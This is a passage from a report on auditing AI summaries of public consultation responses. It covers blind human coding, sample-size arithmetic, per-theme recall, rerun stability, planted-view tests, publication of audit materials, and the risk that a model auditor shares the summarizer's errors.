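| Plant invented views | A view needs more than 20 mentions to survive | Real views that differ from the planted ones |

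### Reading a sample without the tool's labels

Two people should separately read the same random sample of responses and note every point in their own words. They should do this before seeing the tool's themes, because reviewers who start from a tool's labels tend to accept them. They should then resolve any differences between their notes and check whether each point appears in the tool's list of themes and in the summary.

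The sample should come from everything the department received, including responses that a filter removed. Mahajan tuned his off-topic filter on 200 responses that two reviewers had labelled, and it agreed with them more than 98% of the time. He also told the model that judged borderline cases to keep responses opposing AI if they engaged with the question.

Blind coding can show which part of a system is failing. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) examined how US environmental rules changed after public comment. The researchers used software to extract each obligation from a rule, match comments to it and classify how it changed. They checked each task by coding samples independently. Of 66 extracted obligations, 95% were genuine. In a sample of 100, the software agreed closely with people on whether a comment addressed an obligation, with a kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance agreement and 1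 is perfect agreement). Kappa was lower, about 0.70, on whether the comment supported or opposed the obligation. The software could not reliably distinguish a change of wording from a change of substance.

A single score for the whole system might have hidden that failure, so a department should likewise test its filters, list of themes, mapping and prose separately. Coders need to start from the responses because the 95% figure measures how much of what the software extracted was real, not how much it missed.

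### How many responses to read

If a share *p* of responses express a view, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

| Share of responses that express the view | Sample for a 95% chance of at least one | Sample in which to expect 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 400 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,000 |
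| 0.5% | 598 | 4,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 20,000 |

These figures assume that the sample is a small part of the consultation. With only 1,000 responses, the council needs to read 258 for a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten about ambulances.

A sample large enough to find one rare view may still miss others. If 1% of respondents hold each of ten views, a sample of 299 responses has a 95% chance of including any particular one, but only about a 60% chance of including all ten. Raising the chance of including all ten to 95% takes about 530 responses. Samples also need to be larger if coders overlook passing remarks. If coders notice such remarks 70% of the time, they need to read 427 responses instead of 299 for a 95% chance of noticing a view held by 1% of respondents.

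In a large consultation, sampling can't reliably find a view that only a handful of people hold. If ten people out of 100,000 mention ambulances, coders would have to read almost 26,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing one of them. The department can improve its chances by also reading the responses most likely to contain a point the tool missed, such as those that match no theme or have low coverage scores. It should report these results separately, because responses chosen this way can't show how often the tool misses points overall.

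If coders check 300 random responses and find that the tool missed nothing, they can be 95% confident that it misses something in fewer than about 1% of responses. For *n* checks without a miss, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. In a consultation with 100,000 responses, that still allows for almost 1,000 with a missed point. The limit is also an average over all themes, so the miss rate for a single theme could be higher. To show with the same confidence that the tool misses fewer than 1% of ambulance warnings, coders would need to check about 300 ambulance warnings without finding a miss.

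### Checking claims and stance

For each claim in the summary, a reviewer reads the responses cited for it and records whether they make that point, take the same side and match any number given. One sentence may contain several claims. For "They feared longer car journeys and a loss of trade for local shops", the reviewer checks separately whether the responses raise longer journeys, whether they raise lost trade, and whether the people who raised these concerns opposed the closure.

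The lower agreement on stance in Fan and Yao's study suggests that reviewers need to take particular care when judging stance. They should have a label for conditional support, so that "yes, if ambulances can get through" is not recorded as a simple yes or no. They can also use the blind sample to check the totals. With 300 responses, the council can estimate support for the closure to within about five percentage points, which is enough to catch a badly wrong figure.

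### Measuring recall theme by theme

For each theme, the auditor takes the responses that people placed under it and calculates the tool's recall, the share that the tool also placed there. Twenty responses per theme are barely enough, because if the tool finds 16 of 20, its recall is 80% but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%.

*In your own words* (2026), a study of free-text survey answers about race, gender and sexual orientation, tested 24 themes individually. People and a language model each labelled 100 random responses per theme, and the median kappa was 0.65. This method works for common themes, but if a theme appears in 1% of responses, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. For rare themes, auditors can search all the responses using keywords and a second model, and read everything the search finds. They should also read a random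 sample of the remaining responses to estimate what the search missed.

A good overall score can hide very poor results on part of the data. Spangher and colleagues trained a model to match US comments with the text of regulations, as one step in a longer process. Its F1 score was 0.69 overall and between 0.73 and 0.81 for four agencies, including the aviation regulator. For six others, including the food and drug regulator, it was below 0.1. Each of those six had only 1 to 25 true matches in the test data, so their scores are uncertain. A department that finds so few examples of a theme should read them all rather than rely on a score.

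### Comparing groups and rerunning the tool

A random sample of 300 road responses would include about 30 of the 100 from disabled people. Even if the summary missed nothing in those 30, its miss rate across all 100 could be almost 10%, so the council should read them all. If it doesn't know who the respondents are, it can compare clusters of similar responses and read the ones the summary seems to cover worst.

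To test stability, the auditor runs the tool on the same responses at least five times, in different orders, and compares the themes and wording of the summaries. If the ambulance theme appears in 60% of runs, there is a 99% chance that at least one of five runs will include it. The auditor should repeat this test when the developer changes the model or the prompt.

### Asking respondents whether they recognise their view

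The raters in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* judged how well a summary represented their opinion, which the model had never read. A department can instead send its draft summary to the people whose responses it processed and ask, "Does this include your main point? If not, what is missing?" This is more useful than asking whether they are satisfied, since people may dislike an accurate summary that shows they are outnumbered.

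Asking respondents to check the summary is especially good at finding rare omissions, because each person knows what to look for. If 30% of people reply, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten who raised the ambulance route will reply. If only 10% reply, it falls to 65%. One complaint is enough for staff to reread the original response and search for others like it.

Those who reply won't be a random sample, so the department should not claim that a certain share of all respondents felt represented. It should also offer other ways to reply, such as by phone, or it may miss people who struggle with written English.

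### Planted-view tests

A planted-view test measures how many people have to make a point before the tool reports it. The auditor invents a view that no respondent holds, writes responses that express it, adds them to a copy of the real data and reruns the tool. The auditor starts with one planted response per 1,000, then tries 5, 10 and 20 to find the lowest frequency at which the view appears in the summary.

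In the road example, the planted view could be that the bollards would keep repair lorries from reaching an electricity substation. This is about as specific and serious as the ambulance warning, and the auditor can search the responses to confirm that no real respondent raised it. The view counts as lost unless the summary reports the substation warning specifically, so a mention of "concerns over access" is not enough.

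The auditor needs several runs at each frequency, because a view may survive a single run by luck. The table shows the expected results for the hypothetical tool used earlier. That tool records a theme only if at least two mentions fall in the same batch of 50. It then makes two condensation passes, each with a one in five chance of losing the theme by merging it into another.

| Planted responses per 1,000 | Runs in which a batch names the view | Runs in which it keeps its own theme |
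|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 41% | 26% |
| 10 | 93% | 60% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 64% |

If the council requires the view to appear in the summary in at least 19 of 20 runs, this tool will almost certainly fail at all four frequencies. With only one run at ten mentions per 1,000, it would have a 60% chance of passing. Recording the result after each step also shows what to fix. Going from 10 to 20 mentions hardly helps, because most of the remaining loss happens during condensation.

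The closest published test is *MIMDE* (Francis, Esnaashari and colleagues, 2024), from the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers asked over 1,000 people five invented consultation questions, such as whether a ban on pavement parking would improve accessibility. They then had language models write similar answers, each built around one to three known points, and asked 20 models to list the points in both the human and the generated answers.

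The models scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher on the artificial answers. GPT-4, for example, found 84% of the points in the artificial answers and 64% in the human ones. Models that found more points in one set also tended to find more in the other (correlation 0.71). But when models had to assign the points to individual answers, their recall on the two sets was almost unrelated (correlation 0.13). Planted responses may therefore help a department choose a tool for finding views, but they will probably make the tool look more sensitive than it is, and they are a poor test of whether its counts are right.

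The test also did not include rare views. Each artificial answer contained about two points from a list of 6 to 15, so if the researchers drew the points evenly, each one appeared in roughly 13% to 33% of answers.

In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) planted known points in sets of 100 artificial conversations or news articles, then scored summaries on whether they covered the points and cited the right documents. When GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus received all the documents at once, they scored below 20% on the combined measure, compared with an estimated 56% for people. Newer models are much stronger, but departments could still use this design because it tests coverage and citations together. However, each point appeared in at least five of the 100 documents, so the test did not include rare views.

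DSIT reported no figures for rare themes in its synthetic test of Consult. No published test appears to measure how a view's chance of appearing in a summary changes as its frequency falls from 20 to 1 per 1,000.

The details of the planted responses affect the result:

- People should write them, since model-written answers seem to make points easier to find.
- A second person should confirm that each one expresses the view. Francis and colleagues suspect that their models left out some of the points they were told to include.
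- Some should state the view briefly and others should mention it in a long response about something else. The auditor can also vary the writer's stated occupation, as Kim and colleagues did.
- They should enter at the start of the process. A response added after the spam filter can't show whether the filter would have removed it.
- The staff who edit the themes should not know which responses are planted, because they might otherwise protect them.

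The auditor must keep the planted responses out of the real analysis, or the council could end up reporting views that nobody holds.

### Who should audit, and what to publish

The team that built a tool can run most of these tests, but it should not set the pass marks or grade the results alone. The policy team should not do so alone either, because it may favour the proposal. For a consultation on a road closure, an analyst from another part of the council could set the marks and grade the results. A national benefits reform justifies an outside body with access to the original responses. Spangher and colleagues report that at least seven US federal agencies use AI to help analyse comments, so a shared audit team could serve several of them.

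Outsiders can check the work only if the department publishes enough of it. Geist (2026) notes that because the Canadian government posted all 32 expert reports, readers could compare them with its account. Attard-Frost argues that peer reviewers would severely scrutinise the ministry's method. For each consultation, a department should publish:

- the responses, without personal details, and the number it excluded for each reason
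- the prompts, model version and settings
- the long list of themes, the final list and every merger or deletion in between
- the themes assigned to each response
- the audit plan and all its results, including failures

Mahajan also proposes publishing coverage scores with every report. The reports would need to break these scores down by cluster, because his overall exclusion rate stays at around 16% whether a summary is good or bad.

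Writing for Reboot Democracy, Noveck proposes five standards for governments that use AI to listen to the public: fidelity to what people said, preservation of plurality and disagreement, traceability to the evidence, contestability by those represented, and a clear connection to decisions. Blind coding and claim checks test fidelity, while planted views and comparisons between groups help test whether a summary preserves plurality and disagreement.

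A reader should be able to trace each sentence of a summary to the responses behind it, and a respondent should be able to trace their response to the sentence that covers it or to a note that none does. In 2017, the US communications regulator, the FCC, received about 25 million comments on its internet rules, many of them from mass campaigns. It made its replies partly traceable by citing individual comments, which was unusual. Years later, Spangher and colleagues tested their software on about 1,200 of these links, and it found 88% of them.

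A summary is contestable only if people can get it changed. The council could publish the draft two weeks before the decision, name an official to answer complaints, and pass any unresolved ones to the councillor. An audit of the summary can't establish whether the final standard is met, because a councillor can read an accurate account of the ambulance warning and still ignore it.

### What should follow a failed test

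The department should decide how it will respond to a failed audit before it sees the results, when it is under less pressure to excuse a failure. If the blind sample shows that the summary left out the ambulance route, staff should add it to the summary, then search all 1,000 responses for other mentions, find out which step left it out, and check what else that step removed.

Other failures need different repairs. If staff find an unsupported claim, they should recheck every claim. If recall for a theme is low, they should count that theme by hand or publish no count. If the summary covers a group badly, someone should read all of that group's responses. *In your own words* checked for themes that its method had missed and found that a longer list of themes would capture many of them, though the themes would overlap more.

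After a repair, the auditor needs a new sample and new planted views, because staff can fix every known error without improving anything else. If the tool still omits views below a certain frequency, the report should include that limit, and staff should read the responses themselves if a rare point could be serious. A council that runs out of time should postpone the decision or tell the councillor which tests the summary failed.

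### Cost, privacy and shared errors

An audit uses up some of the time saved by a model, but blind coding takes less time than some departments already spend on checks. DSIT reports that people took six hours in its 2024 test. If that covers one adviser's 600 answers, coding takes about 36 seconds per answer. At that rate, two people could each code 300 answers to each of 17 questions in a combined 102 hours or so. In the Incubator for AI's disability benefits evaluation, reviewers checked 87,738 answers with Consult's labels in view, which would take more than 460 hours at the median of 19 seconds each. Blind coding would have taken less than a quarter of that time and provided a benchmark free of the tool's influence.

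Planted-view tests are cheap for a small consultation. Twenty runs at each of four frequencies makes 80 runs, which would cost about US$1,000 at the US$13 per run spent in Hamilton's pilot. At the £240 that Consult cost for the water consultation, they would cost £19,200. Auditors of a large consultation could save money by planting several unrelated views in each run. A council with only a few hundred short responses should read them all instead.

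Privacy is a stronger objection to publishing responses than to auditing them. A respondent who describes her illness and her street may be identifiable even without her name. The department can tell respondents beforehand what it will publish, remove identifying details, and let approved researchers see the originals under a confidentiality agreement.

Removing too much information about who commented also makes an audit harder. The US government's comment website hid the names of organisations in the data that Fan and Yao used, so they had to infer from titles whether a comment came from an organisation. One method classified 28.6% of comments as organisational, and a stricter one classified 14.4%. Labelling each published comment "individual" or "organisation" would have avoided this without naming anyone.

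The most serious technical objection to using a model as an auditor is that it may make the same mistakes as the summarization tool. Suppose each misses 20% of ambulance warnings. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 4% of the warnings. If their errors coincide, for example because neither recognizes "the crew always comes down our road" as a warning, both will miss the same 20% and the audit will find no omissions.

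Agreement between two models can't show that either is right. Spangher and colleagues found that a second model agreed with the first on 92.9% of 1,000 matches. They also had people check 50 labels from each of 11 steps, and the people judged 95% correct. The human check is better evidence because it doesn't depend on another model.

Models are still useful for screening many drafts. In Laban and colleagues' test, scoring 200 summaries took people 13 hours and cost $325, while GPT-4o cost about $7. GPT-4o's coverage scores were only slightly less reliable, with a correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.77 between people. But Francis and colleagues found that even the best model had an F1 score of only 0.81 when judging whether two points were the same, and they recommend that people make this judgment when the results need to be reliable.

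People make mistakes as well. In the same study, all three annotators chose exactly the same points for only 23% of responses, so an audit needs two coders who discuss their differences. Using a judge from another developer may reduce the overlap in errors, but the department needs the human-coded sample to measure any that remains.
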